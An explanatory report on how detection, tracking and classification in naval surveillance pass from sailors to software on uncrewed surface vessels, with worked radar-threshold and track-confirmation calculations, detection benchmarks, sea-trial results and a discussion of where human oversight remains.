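# Automating detection and tracking in unmanned naval surveillance: which steps pass to machines first, and how oversight changes

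## What the surveillance loop is and who does each step

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard, steered by software, a remote operator or both. Navies and coast guards use USVs for surveillance, among other jobs. Surveillance means finding the ships and boats in a stretch of sea, following them and working out what they are. On a crewed warship, a team of sailors does this work on every watch.

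Cost is a large part of the case for uncrewed naval surveillance. In June 2025, Denmark's armed forces began a trial of four robotic sailboats in the Baltic and North Seas, amid a wave of damage to undersea cables and pipelines. Peter Viggo Jakobsen of the Royal Danish Defence College explained in a report carried by Newsday (2025) that Denmark needs a constant presence on the water but cannot afford a warship to trail every Russian vessel.

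### The loop

Surveillance at sea is a loop. A sensor supplies a raw signal, such as a radar echo or a patch of a camera image. Seven steps follow, and the last changes where the sensor points next. In the table, a contact is any object on the water that a sensor or a person has noticed but no one has identified yet.

| Step | Question | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is this signal an object, or only waves, rain or birds? | A detection |
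| Mark | Is this a separate contact to follow? | A contact with its own number (engineers call this track initiation) |
| Track | Where is it, and how is it moving? | A track: a running estimate of position, course and speed |
| Classify | What type of vessel is it? | A type, such as fishing boat, tanker or warship |
| Identify | Which particular vessel is it? | A name or registration, or a match with a vessel someone is looking for |
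| Report | Who needs to know? | A message to a ship or headquarters |
| Redirect | Where should the sensor look next? | An order to the sensor or to the vessel carrying it |

The steps do not always happen in that order. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a receiver may pick up a ship's name before radar detects the ship.

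### One fishing boat, from a crewed ship

On a US Navy ship, the surveillance loop runs through the combat information center, where sailors gather reports from radar, lookouts and radio, plot and evaluate them, and pass the results to the bridge. In *Division Officer Training*, a US Navy course for junior officers, the surface search radar operator has the central job of detecting, tracking and reporting every surface contact and working out how close each one will pass. Lookouts on deck search the same water by eye.

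In a training script in Integrated Publishing's *Lookout Excercise*, the forward lookout finds a fishing boat that is about 6,000 yards away and does not show on the ship's radar.

The U.S. Navy's *Lookout Training Handbook* (2005) describes the human eye as the only guard against contacts that slip through blind spots in radar coverage. The Navy trains lookouts to search with binoculars in steps of five degrees and pause about five seconds at each, since a moving eye sees almost nothing. It also tells them to report at once, even on a hunch. According to the handbook, an officer will never reprimand a lookout for reporting an object but will surely do so for failing to report one. The Navy thus accepts many false alarms in order to miss few contacts.

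Next, someone labels the boat a "skunk", the Navy's word for a surface contact, and gives it its own identifying letters. When a radar operator proposes such a label, a supervisor or the watch officer has to confirm it before it is passed on.

For a contact on radar, the operator would now build a track from successive echoes. Here the people on the bridge track the boat by eye. They see its bearing drift steadily to the right, which means that it will pass clear, and they plan their next turn around it. A lookout also has an advantage at this step, because he or she can see the angle of a ship's hull change. According to another Integrated Publishing manual, sailors plotting radar echoes do not always notice a turn straight away.

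The lookout describes the boat as a small fishing boat, and the bridge adds that it is wooden, with two people aboard. The script calls this "identified", but in the table's terms it is classification, because nobody has learned which fishing boat it is. A crew that only wants to avoid a collision doesn't need to know that.

The lookout, bridge and information center then pass reports to one another, and each listener repeats the message back. Sailors also log the time, bearing and range at which every radar contact appeared and faded, so an officer can check later. For the redirect step, a companion page from Integrated Publishing describes a lookout who has found nothing in a narrow sector ahead. The information center orders the lookout to keep looking there.

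People also make mistakes in these steps. In a training case on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an undermanned information center reported ten tracks due to pass within 5,000 yards. It calculated that one of them would pass 200 yards to starboard, while the bridge's radar display put the same ship 350 yards to port. The officer of the deck then saw the ship's white lights and mistook them for those of a ship seen from behind. The crew had detected the ship, but they misinterpreted the information, and communication between the information center and the bridge failed.

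Some of the equipment in these manuals is old, but the U.S. Navy's standard for the sailors who do this job still lists interpreting and evaluating radar presentations and making recommendations to senior leaders (U.S. Navy, 2026).

### The same boat, from an uncrewed one

Suppose now that the fishing boat crosses the path of a Voyager, a ten-metre sailing drone made by the Californian company Saildrone and tested by Denmark. The nearest person on duty is hundreds of miles away on a watch floor, a room where people receive surveillance reports and act on them.

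The surveillance loop starts with a person. Saildrone's founder, Richard Jenkins, says in *Bay Area drone technology provides seagoing security across oceans* (Didion, 2025) that staff give the craft a waypoint or an area to work in, and its software chooses the route. About 20 sensors then collect signals, and an onboard computer processes them.

Software does the detecting. A machine-learning model picks objects out of the camera images, and the system combines them with radar and AIS data, according to *The Saildrone Voyager Can Provide Constant Protection At Sea*, a promotional piece in Trajectory Magazine. Most of this happens on the vessel because satellite bandwidth is limited and high-resolution images are expensive to send, as Robotics & Automation News (2023) reported. People ashore therefore work largely from the software's results. The software's counterpart to the lookout's rule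 about hunches is a threshold that engineers normally set before the boat comes into view.

Software also gives the contact a number and links its successive detections into a track. To classify the contact, the model compares the image with the types of vessel in its training data. The system then checks whether any AIS broadcast matches the contact's position. If none does, the boat is called a "dark vessel". International rules require AIS on large ships but not on most small boats, so a wooden fishing boat may be dark for innocent reasons.

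Identification is the step most likely to need a person again. A boat that broadcasts on AIS sends its name with the signal. Otherwise, someone ashore may have to search a picture for a registration number, or ask a ship or aircraft to go and look.

The report appears as a mark on a screen on the watch floor. Task Force 59, a US Navy unit in Bahrain, tries out uncrewed systems. The Navy described a single display there that showed watchstanders the relevant data from many craft at once. To redirect the sensor, watchstanders have to get the vessel moved. Saildrone's pilots monitor the fleet around the clock and can change a craft's course remotely. But the company's Voyager travels at about five knots, and many fishing boats can outrun it, so it may be more useful to send something faster.

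On the crewed ship, people took part in every step. In the unmanned system, they choose the area at the start and handle the report at the end, and in between they may do nothing unless they need to identify a contact.

### Kinds of vessel and what they carry

The Voyager belongs to the slow, long-endurance group. Saildrone says it can run for 100 days between service stops and supply at most 3.5 kilowatts to its payload. The company told Shephard that the Voyager's surveillance equipment consists of an AIS transceiver, a camera array, a digital radar and underwater microphones (*Saildrone details ISR-focused 10m USV, Voyager*). Craft like this suit waters where a navy wants a constant presence and does not need to chase anything.

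Small, fast craft trade endurance for speed. Laursen (2026), in *Unmanned Vessels Proliferate in today's "Hybrid Navy Extravaganza"*, described the Comet, a 13-metre boat from the American firm BlackSea Technologies that can exceed 45 knots. Its missions include surveillance, escort, mine countermeasures and surface warfare. A smaller BlackSea boat, the Chaser, carries radar and cameras along with a missile launcher and a gun, so a craft that tracks a target may also be armed to attack it.

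Medium vessels are small ships. Saildrone's Spectre is 52 metres long and reaches 30 knots. Seahawk, a US Navy prototype by the defence company Leidos, displaces 145 long tons and can run for months without a crew or routine maintenance, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). Their size allows more electrical power, swappable payloads and a higher mast.

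The height of the mast limits how far the Voyager can see. Jenkins puts its view at 20 to 30 miles in the open ocean, but that can hold only for tall ships. The Voyager's wing rises six metres. From that height, a boat standing a metre and a half out of the water is hidden by the curve of the earth beyond roughly eight nautical miles, even from radar. Waves hide things much closer in. Vision Systems Design's *Nautitech, Sea.AI GmbH Adding Machine Vision Safety Features to Seafaring Sailboats* explains that the makers of a camera system for yachts mount it at the masthead because waves block both thermal and low-light cameras.

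The usual sensors make up for one another's gaps, and each is better at some steps than at others. Radar gives the range and bearing needed for a track, by day or night, but its echoes reveal little about what the object is. A daylight camera shows the type of vessel and sometimes its name. A thermal camera detects the heat of an engine or a body after dark, but with less detail. An AIS receiver picks up the identity a vessel reports for itself, if the vessel chooses to send one. Radio detection picks up a vessel's other transmissions, such as its radar or its crew's radio calls, and can give their direction even when AIS is off.

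### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a step. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve the step. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the machine proceeds and nobody is in a position to stop it in time.

People often apply these phrases to a whole vessel, which causes confusion because one vessel can fit all three. The Voyager's pilots, for example, watch its course and can change it, so they are on the loop for steering. They are mostly out of the loop for detection, because nobody ashore approves each detection or can correct a miss in images that never left the boat. A navy could still require a watch officer to approve every identification before it goes to another ship, which would put a human in the loop for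 that step alone.

The yacht camera is a simpler case. It detects floating objects and sounds an alert, and the skipper decides whether the object is a hazard or something harmless, such as a seagull. Detection is fully automatic, but the makers do not call the camera autonomous because a person has to interpret the alert.

Crewed ships had the same arrangement before this software existed. When a junior radar operator's label for a contact has to wait for a supervisor's approval, the supervisor is the human in the loop and the operator fills the machine's role.

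So readers can conclude little from the word "autonomous" in an announcement. Leidos says that Seahawk supports autonomous navigation and perception. Naval Today lists the vessel's capabilities as avoiding collisions, keeping out of restricted areas and holding a course without GPS, which are all steering functions. The list does not show who, if anyone, approves a classification.

### How far navies had got by late 2026

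The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in 2021 to test commercial craft in the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. Two years later it had run about 15 types of drone for 55,000 hours, according to Nextgov's *Navy’s 2-year-old robot task force eyes more AI*. Its commander wanted software alerts good enough for one sailor to control up to 100 drones. Contractors generally owned and operated the craft, so the person on the loop was often a contractor's employee. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, expected that to change if the Navy extended the arrangement to military missions.

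Denmark offers the best-documented case outside the United States. When its trial began, SpaceWar reported that Kim Jørgensen, the country's armaments director, was "quite eager to see" how an uncrewed vessel would cope in busy waters. The deployment lasted six months, and Saildrone's *6 Months, 92% Uptime* reports that four craft counted more than 170,000 unique vessels, or over 900 a day, too many for any watch floor to study one by one. The company gives no count of missed vessels or false alarms, so its figure shows how much the craft reported but not how accurately. A Saildrone manager told Janes (2026) in February that about ten countries in the region had expressed interest and were signing contracts or close to signing, but gave no details of the contracts. Elsewhere, the Turkish company Aselsan and a Chilean shipbuilder unveiled a joint USV in December, according to Newsroom America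 (2026).

In September 2026 the US Navy announced that it would buy 30 larger vessels, all medium USVs, at an average of $40 million each. Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies will supply ten each. Harper (2026) reports in *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* that the sea trials before the order assessed, among other things, the vessels' "ability to see and understand the surrounding maritime environment". First deliveries are due before the end of fiscal 2027, so most of this fleet does not exist yet.

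On October 14 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, disclosed that a USV had deployed with a carrier strike group for the first time, alongside the USS Theodore Roosevelt. Leidos had already identified the vessel as Seahawk. The group left San Diego in late September according to Naval Today, or on October 8 according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021 and was meant mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not disclosed what it carries now. It is also unclear who would take over such a craft if the ship controlling it were lost, a question that Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised in November.

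## Detection: separating a vessel from the sea around it

An uncrewed vessel's software has to decide, for each patch of sea the sensors cover, whether a signal comes from an object or the background. Radar software uses a short formula to compare each echo with the echoes around it. Camera software uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Somebody has to choose a detection threshold for both.

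### How radar picks out an echo

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and measures the echoes. Its software divides the sea around it into cells, each covering a short stretch of distance and a narrow slice of bearing, and records the strength of the echo from each cell. Ships reflect radio energy well, but so does the surface of the sea. Engineers call the sea's unwanted echoes sea clutter.

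One fixed threshold for the whole scan works badly, because clutter is stronger close to the radar than far away and changes with the weather. A threshold high enough for rough water nearby would hide small boats in quieter water farther out. Since the 1960s, engineers have therefore used thresholds that adjust to the local clutter, a method called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection.

*An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (Weinberg, 2017) describes the procedure. The software selects a cell to test and skips the cells right beside it, because the echo of a large ship can spill into them. It then averages the echo power in *N* cells farther out on both sides and multiplies the average by a number, *a*. If the echo power in the tested cell is higher than the result, the software reports a detection. It then repeats the test on the next cell.

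The false alarm rate depends on a. In the simplest model of clutter, echo power follows an exponential distribution, which means that weak echoes are common and strong ones become steadily rarer. The chance that a cell with no boat in it will trigger a detection is then:

false alarm probability = (1 + a/N)^(−N)

The strength of the clutter does not appear in this formula. The sea can get rougher and the false alarm rate will stay the same, provided that the clutter keeps its exponential shape and is even across the cells in the average. An engineer can also turn the formula round, as *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) does, and calculate the a that gives a chosen false alarm rate. (Weinberg multiplies the sum of the cells instead of their average, which comes to the same thing with a smaller multiplier.)

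A boat's echo fluctuates from scan to scan as the boat rolls and turns. If that fluctuation is also exponential, the chance of detecting the boat on one scan is:

detection probability = (1 + a/(N(1 + S)))^(−N)

Here S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the average power of the boat's echo divided by the average power of the background. With no boat, S is zero and the formula reduces to the first one.

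### What a stricter threshold costs

A hypothetical radar has 800,000 cells in each scan and N = 16. A boat somewhere in the scan has an S of 31.6, or 15 decibels.

Suppose the engineer accepts one false alarm in every 10,000 cells. The multiplier a is then about 12.45, and each scan produces 80 false alarms on average. If the radar turns 24 times a minute, with one scan per turn, it produces about 115,000 false alarms an hour, more than the people on a watch floor could investigate.

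The engineer might therefore allow only one false alarm in a million cells. That raises a to about 21.9 and cuts the average number of false alarms per scan to 0.8, a hundredth of what it was before. But the boat's echo now has to exceed a much higher threshold, so the chance of detecting it on a given scan falls from 0.69 to 0.52.

The table adds a stronger and a weaker echo, worked out with the same formulas.

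| Boat's echo relative to the background (S) | Chance of detection at 1 false alarm in 10,000 cells | Chance of detection at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (20 decibels) | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 31.6 (15 decibels) | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 10 (10 decibels) | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The stricter setting hardly affects the chance of detecting the boat with the strong echo, but it cuts the chance of detecting the boat with the weak echo by more than half. Low boats made of wood or plastic tend to have weak echoes, and both smugglers and many fishermen use such boats.

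Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides what the radar will miss. At the looser setting, the software misses the middle boat on 31 scans out of 100, and at the stricter one on 48. The software is working correctly in both cases. A false alarm appears on the screen and a missed boat doesn't, so the people on the watch floor can see that a stricter setting has cleaned up the display, but not which boats it has removed along with the clutter. The US Navy takes the looser approach with its lookouts, instructing them to report a hunch and let someone else dismiss it.

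These probabilities are for a single scan. The radar may miss a boat on one scan and detect it on the next, so tracking software combines results from successive scans.

Some of the loss comes from estimating the clutter from only 16 cells. If the clutter's average strength were known exactly, a multiplier of 9.2 would keep false alarms to one in 10,000 cells, and the chance of detecting the middle boat would be 0.75 instead of 0.69. Weinberg uses a detector of this kind as an upper bound on performance. Averaging more cells narrows the gap, but a longer row is also more likely to include coast or another ship.

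### When the sea does not fit the formula

The exponential model suited the radars of the 1960s, which had large cells. According to Weinberg, clutter changed radically once radars had finer cells and narrower beams. Very strong echoes now occur much more often than the model predicts, so a threshold meant to give 80 false alarms per scan can give many more. This is why *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) distinguishes the false alarm rate an engineer sets from the rate measured in a test. If the engineer raises the threshold to remove the extra false alarms, the radar will miss more boats with weak echoes.

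A nearby ship can also hide a small boat from the radar. If a larger vessel with a steady echo 100 times as strong as the background lies in one of the 16 cells that the software averages, it raises the average to about seven times its proper value, and the threshold rises with it. At the looser setting, the chance of detecting the middle boat falls from 0.69 to about 0.06. Engineers can reduce the effect by sorting the neighbouring cells by strength and using, say, the second strongest in place of the average. In Weinberg's simulations, this method performed much better than averaging next to a strong second target, though slightly worse when there wasn't one.

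The edge of a patch of rough water can also make the threshold wrong. When the tested cell is in calm water and some of its neighbours are in rough water, the threshold is too high and the radar is more likely to miss a boat. When the tested cell is in rough water and the average still includes calm cells, the threshold is too low, and in Weinberg's simulation the false alarm rate jumped above its intended level.

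Researchers have tried to address the problem by training neural networks to learn what clutter looks like. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026), for example, trains a network to reconstruct radar signals that contain only clutter. A signal that the network reconstructs badly may contain a boat.

The published tests give little indication of how such methods would perform in service. *RadarPLM* (2025) compares detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.005, because its test set has only about 6,000 samples of clutter and a lower rate would leave too few false alarms to compare. *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models* (2025) uses a rate of 0.002 and tests on radar recordings from Canada's east coast made in November 1993. These rates are 50 and 20 times the looser setting of the radar in the example and, at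 one decision per cell, would produce 4,000 and 1,600 false alarms on each of its scans. The tests can show that one method beats another at those rates, but a navy would want results at a rate of one in a million, and measuring that takes millions of samples of empty sea.

### How a camera detects a boat

Programmers used to write by hand the rules for finding a ship in an image. For a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Development of a vision-based situational awareness capability for unmanned surface vessels*, Toh (2017) built a program that removed the background, looked for edges and drew a box around what was left. Shadows caused errors, and the filter that worked best on colour video failed on infrared.

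A neural network learns its detection rules from labeled examples. People first draw a box around every vessel in thousands of images. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its boxes closer to the human ones. When the trained network receives a new image, it produces a list of boxes, each with a label such as "vessel" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

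The software keeps only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold, which does the same job as the multiplier in radar. A confidence score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean an even chance of a boat, and scores from different networks are not comparable. When Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, displayed the results of many networks side by side, they used each network's default threshold, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan (2025), in *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification*, tested a drone system off Abu Dhabi that also discarded unusually small or large boxes.

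Researchers score a network by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of its boxes that contain a vessel, and recall is the share of the vessels present that it finds. If 100 vessels are in view and a network draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, its precision is 0.89 and its recall is 0.80. Recall is the same measure as a radar's probability of detection.

Precision has no exact counterpart in radar, because it depends on how many boats are present. A network that draws one false box in every 100 images will have high precision in a busy port, but at the same threshold it could have low precision in a nearly empty stretch of ocean, where most of its few boxes would be false.

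Most benchmarks summarize a network's performance in one number, average precision (AP), which combines its precision and recall at every possible confidence threshold. A detection counts as correct only if the network's box overlaps the box drawn by a human closely enough. The usual test divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and the result must exceed a set value. The standard AP averages the results for values from 0.50 to 0.95, while AP50 uses only the most lenient value, 0.50.

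### What the benchmarks found

WUTDet is the largest of these recent studies. Liang and colleagues collected 100,576 daylight-camera images containing 381,378 ships in the waters around Zhoushan in China. They took most of the images from a 35-metre port supply vessel over three months. They trained 20 networks on 80 percent of the images and held back 10 percent for the final test.

The best network scored an average precision (AP) of 71.8 out of 100. It scored 88.4 on large ships but 56.7 on ships covering an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels. These small ships made up about a third of those in the images, and on the open sea most vessels are far away and so appear small. One network's score on small ships rose from 3.7 to 34.5 when it received higher-resolution images, but its speed fell from about eight images a second to three. The team measured speed on a powerful desktop graphics card,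 and a vessel with a few kilowatts for its whole payload may have to use less computing power.

The best network scored 71.9 in normal conditions, 70.7 in glare and 65.5 in rain, but 72.9 in both fog and low light. The fog score is probably higher than the normal score partly because the fog images were less crowded, with fewer than three ships each against about four in the normal images. Liang and colleagues also removed frames with severe blur or no ships, and people could draw boxes only around ships they could see. Ships completely hidden by fog were therefore left out of the test, so missing them did not lower the network's score.

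Because WUTDet leaves out empty frames, it also can't be used to measure how often a network would report a ship where there is none. This matters for surveillance because a patrolling USV spends much of its time looking at water with no ships on it. The training and test images came from the same waters, so the scores may overstate how well a network would detect ships elsewhere.

The best recent comparison of night-time detection methods is a competition that Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues described in April 2026 in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*. Teams had to find vessels and navigational objects in thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. They had 704 images for training and 173 for checking their work, and the organisers scored them on another 381. The winner's average precision (AP) was 0.487, against 0.314 for the organisers' own fairly standard network.

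The winning entry was far too slow for a patrol. It combined six networks and took about 100 seconds to process one image on a data-centre graphics card, whereas the organisers' network handled about 32 images a second. The winning team had also trained on the test images, without their labels, which a USV could not do with scenes it has not yet encountered. The gap between 0.487 and 0.314 is a rough measure of how much accuracy a navy might give up for speed. The third-placed team got its largest gain by correcting inconsistent labels on wind turbines in the training images, so careless labelling can reduce accuracy as much as a weak network can.

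In the thermal images, too, 63 percent of the objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The poor score on such objects is partly due to how AP works. The median navigational object was about 8 pixels wide and 19 high. If a network's box is two pixels too far to the left, the overlap falls to about 0.6, and the box fails most of the stricter tests. A 100-pixel box with the same error would have an overlap of 0.96. AP50 is more informative for a watch officer who wants to know whether something is out there and would not care about two pixels. The winner's AP50 was 0.827.

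That still leaves some objects undetected, and another contest in the same report suggests that small, separate objects are the main difficulty. Networks had to label every part of a scene viewed from a USV. The winning entry scored 95.8 out of 100 on water, sky and fixed obstacles, but only 37.7 on separate objects such as boats, buoys and swimmers. Its detection rate was lowest for the smallest objects, which were also the most numerous. In November, Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) reported on the workshop's next edition in *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*. It had contests on divers, underwater images and camera motion, but none on detecting surface vessels.

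### Fog, glare, spray and a moving camera

Fog takes contrast out of an image. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, give the standard model, in which each point of a hazy image has the brightness:

g = f·t + A(1 − t)

Here f is the brightness on a clear day, A is the brightness of the haze and t is the fraction of light that gets through. If t is 0.1, only a tenth of the difference in brightness between a ship and the water beside it remains, and the haze adds a uniform grey. The fraction shrinks with distance, so fog hides distant ships first. Engineers also use this equation to add artificial fog to clear images, so that a network can train on bad weather. They add streaks to imitate rain and dim the picture to imitate darkness.

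Other sensors help, but weather affects them too. Liu and colleagues list heavy rain and hot backgrounds as problems for thermal cameras. X-band radar has a short wavelength and detects small targets well, but rain and snow degrade its performance. S-band radar has a longer wavelength and works better in bad weather, but it is worse at resolving small targets. A small boat in heavy rain is therefore hard to detect with any sensor aboard.

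Glare and spray are mainly problems for daylight cameras. In WUTDet, the best network lost only about one point to glare. An older network scored higher in glare (29.0) than in normal conditions (27.1), so glare was not its main weakness. WUTDet has no separate score for spray on the lens, and Liang and colleagues probably removed some of the worst cases when they discarded badly blurred frames. A camera a few metres above the water on a small USV will get wet more often than one on a 35-metre ship.

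A fixed camera on a quay can treat anything that moves as a possible boat, but when the camera is on a vessel at sea, the whole image moves. Saildrone makes this point in *Eyes and Ears at Sea*, and says it had assembled about four million images from its own craft before a US Coast Guard test in 2020. The collection is useful for its size and also because the images show the sea from the height at which the company's cameras work.

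Tests off Abu Dhabi suggest that viewpoint affects detection. Barisic Kulas and colleagues trained one version of a network on images taken from boats and another on a mixture of boat and aerial images, then compared them on 513 images from a drone flown over the sea. The boat-only version scored an AP50 of 0.867 and the mixed version 0.929. The gap was much wider on the stricter AP measure, at 0.517 against 0.773. The boat-only version also gave lower confidence scores to the boats it found, which means more misses at a fixed threshold. The mixed set was larger and included pictures of the boat the drone was looking for, so viewpoint does not explain the whole difference. Still, a navy should be wary of scores from cameras at a different height from its own.

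### What trials at sea have published

Navies run trials because benchmarks cannot establish how well a particular vessel detects boats in particular waters. On September 29, 2023, Saildrone and Joint Interagency Task Force South, a US organisation that works against drug smuggling, completed a test of the Voyager's radar and electronic sensors against surface targets near Key West, Florida. According to U.S. 4th Fleet's *C4F’s Hybrid Fleet Completes Target Detection Test* (2023), the aim was to work out how many Saildrones the fleet would need to cover a given area and how to give them the best chance of detecting suspected drug runners.

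The release calls the test successful but gives no detection rates or false-alarm counts. It also omits the number of targets, their size and distance, and the sea conditions. The Navy may have good reasons for keeping these figures from smugglers, but without them outsiders cannot check any claim about how much sea a given number of Voyagers covers. The number of craft needed depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose a smuggler has to pass several Voyagers in turn, each with an independent chance of detecting the boat. If that chance is 0.7, three Voyagers are enough to detect at least 95 percent of boats, while at 0.5 it takes five. The fleet was already using Saildrones in the Windward Passage, between Cuba and Haiti, when it published the release.

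In October 2020, the U.S. Coast Guard tested an uncrewed boat called the Watcher off Oahu, Hawaii, as part of a study of low-cost commercial technology for purposes such as spotting illegal fishing. Defense Media Network reported that the boat's radar detected other vessels up to five miles away. This is a maximum range and does not account for any vessels the radar missed within that distance. The Coast Guard published a short summary of preliminary results and planned a full report for mid-2021.

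Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues (2025) published far more about a Norwegian trial in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System*. On March 21, 2025, they recorded about ten minutes of data from a radar on the shore of the Trondheim Fjord. Each processed scan had some 874,000 cells, close to the number in the worked example. They sent out two boats with satellite positioning to record their true positions, and used AIS for most of the other traffic. One boat, the Pioner, was 4.7 metres long, low in the water and built of material that reflects radar poorly. The team thought that most of its echo came from the outboard engine and the two people aboard.

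Herrmann and colleagues then ran the same tracking software on the same data with a high and a low detection threshold. Their detector looks for sharp changes in brightness between cells rather than using the averaging formula, but the threshold works in the same way. With the high threshold, the software produced no false tracks, but it never found the Pioner or a stationary fishing boat called the Viking, and it followed the second test boat and a pilot boat reliably only when they were close to the radar. With the low threshold, it found most of the vessels, including the Pioner after about six minutes, but it also produced many short-lived false tracks.

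The trial scored tracks, so it does not give the chance of detecting a boat on a single scan. Conditions were also easier than a USV could expect, because the radar was stationary, about 15 metres above the water, and the wind was moderate. Even so, one setting removed from the results both of the boats that were on the water for the whole recording.

The team's own system avoids the choice between a high and a low threshold. It uses the high threshold for vessels with strong echoes and follows weaker echoes in the raw data over many scans before deciding whether anything is there. It found the Pioner about two minutes sooner than the low threshold did, when the boat was some two kilometres farther out, and produced only two brief false tracks. Processing each scan took 1.06 seconds instead of 0.28, but the system could keep up because a new scan arrived only every 2.5 seconds.

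## Marking and tracking: turning detections into a numbered track

One detection is weak evidence of a boat, because the next scan may show nothing in the same place. Tracking software therefore collects detections over several scans, works out which come from the same object, and numbers that object. It then keeps estimating the object's position, course and speed until the object disappears.

### How a contact gets its number

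A detection that fits no existing track may be a new boat or a false alarm. The software opens a tentative track for it and looks for more detections nearby. A common test is the M-of-N rule, which confirms the track if at least M out of N consecutive scans contain a detection. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses three out of four. Under that rule, two detections, a miss and another detection confirm a track, while one detection and two misses end it.

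Suppose a tracker needs three detections out of five, and the radar has a 0.7 chance of detecting the boat on each scan. The chance of confirming the track within five scans is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five detections. If the radar detects the boat on only half its scans, the result is 0.5. These detection rates are close to the 0.69 and 0.52 that the hypothetical radar achieved against its middle boat at the looser and stricter thresholds.

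A boat that fails the test can pass it later. At 24 scans a minute, five scans take about 12 seconds, so a stricter threshold delays the middle boat's track but rarely prevents it. But the boat with the weakest echo has only about a 0.2 chance of being confirmed in any five scans at the looser threshold, and about 0.03 at the stricter one.

False alarms rarely pass a test that requires detections in at least three of five scans. If the software searches 100 cells around a tentative track, and each cell has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per scan, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in that area is about 1% per scan. The chance of false alarms in three or more of five scans is then about 1 in 100,000.

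That figure is calculated from before the first false alarm. Once a false alarm has opened a tentative track, two more in the next four scans will confirm it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,700. At the looser threshold, the hypothetical radar's 115,000 false alarms an hour would therefore still create nearly 70 false tracks an hour. At the stricter threshold, it would run for more than a year between false tracks. Both figures assume that false alarms on successive scans are independent. Herrmann and colleagues point out that real sea clutter can persist from one scan to the next, so a real radar would produce more false tracks.

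Merchant ships use a slower rule. The plotting aid that large ships must carry needs five detections out of ten, according to *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022).

| Chance of a detection on each scan | Confirmed under 3 of 5 | Confirmed under 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 (false alarms) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40 million |

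The longer rule is better at rejecting false alarms, but it takes twice as many scans and barely helps with weak echoes. On every scan, Herrmann and colleagues' software recalculates the probability that a target exists. It reports the target once that probability passes 0.5, rather than using a fixed count.

### Predicting, matching and updating

The software repeats the same cycle for each track on every scan. It first predicts where the boat should be now, usually assuming the boat has held its course and speed. A boat doing 10 knots moves about 13 metres between scans.

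It then draws a gate around the predicted position and ignores any detection outside it. The size of the gate depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. Suppose the software predicts a range of 5,000 metres with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 20 metres, and the radar measures range with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The difference between the predicted and measured ranges should have a standard deviation of √(20² + 30²), or about 36 metres. A gate that extends three standard deviations each way accepts detections up to 108 metres on either side of the predicted range. On a chart the gate is an ellipse. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) uses such a gate with a marine radar on a small uncrewed boat, and caps its size so that the software cannot match a track with something far away.

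When gates overlap, the software has to decide which detection belongs to which track. The simplest method, which *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) applies to road traffic, is to match the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on. This can create false tracks. Suppose one detection lies 36 metres from track A's predicted position and 44 metres from track B's, and a second lies 54 metres from A's and 134 metres from B's. The method matches the first detection to A, which leaves B without a match because the second detection is outside its gate. The second detection then opens a tentative track for a boat that does not exist. Many trackers instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Here it would match the second detection to A and the first to B.

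Next, the software combines each prediction with its detection, usually with a Kalman filter. This is a weighted average in which the less uncertain number counts for more. If the radar measures 5,030 metres in the example:

weight of the measurement = 20² / (20² + 30²) = 0.31

new range = 5,000 + 0.31 × 30 = 5,009 metres

new standard deviation = √((1 − 0.31) × 20²) ≈ 17 metres

The new estimate is more certain than either the prediction or the measurement alone. But a filter that gives measurements a low weight responds slowly when a boat turns, and a sharp turn may take the boat outside its gate.

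If no detection falls in the gate, the track coasts, meaning the software carries the prediction forward and the uncertainty grows. If the boat's speed is uncertain by two metres a second, the gate in the example grows from about 104 metres on either side at the next scan to about 170 metres at the ninth. A wider gate is more likely to catch the boat again, but also to catch something else.

The merchant-ship plotting aid declares a target lost after nine consecutive scans without an echo. If the scans are independent, a radar that detects a boat on 70 percent of them would miss it nine times in a row about once every 50 hours. At 50 percent, this would happen about every 43 minutes, and at 33 percent, about every four and a half minutes. Boats with weak echoes therefore tend to appear in the log as a series of short tracks with different numbers.

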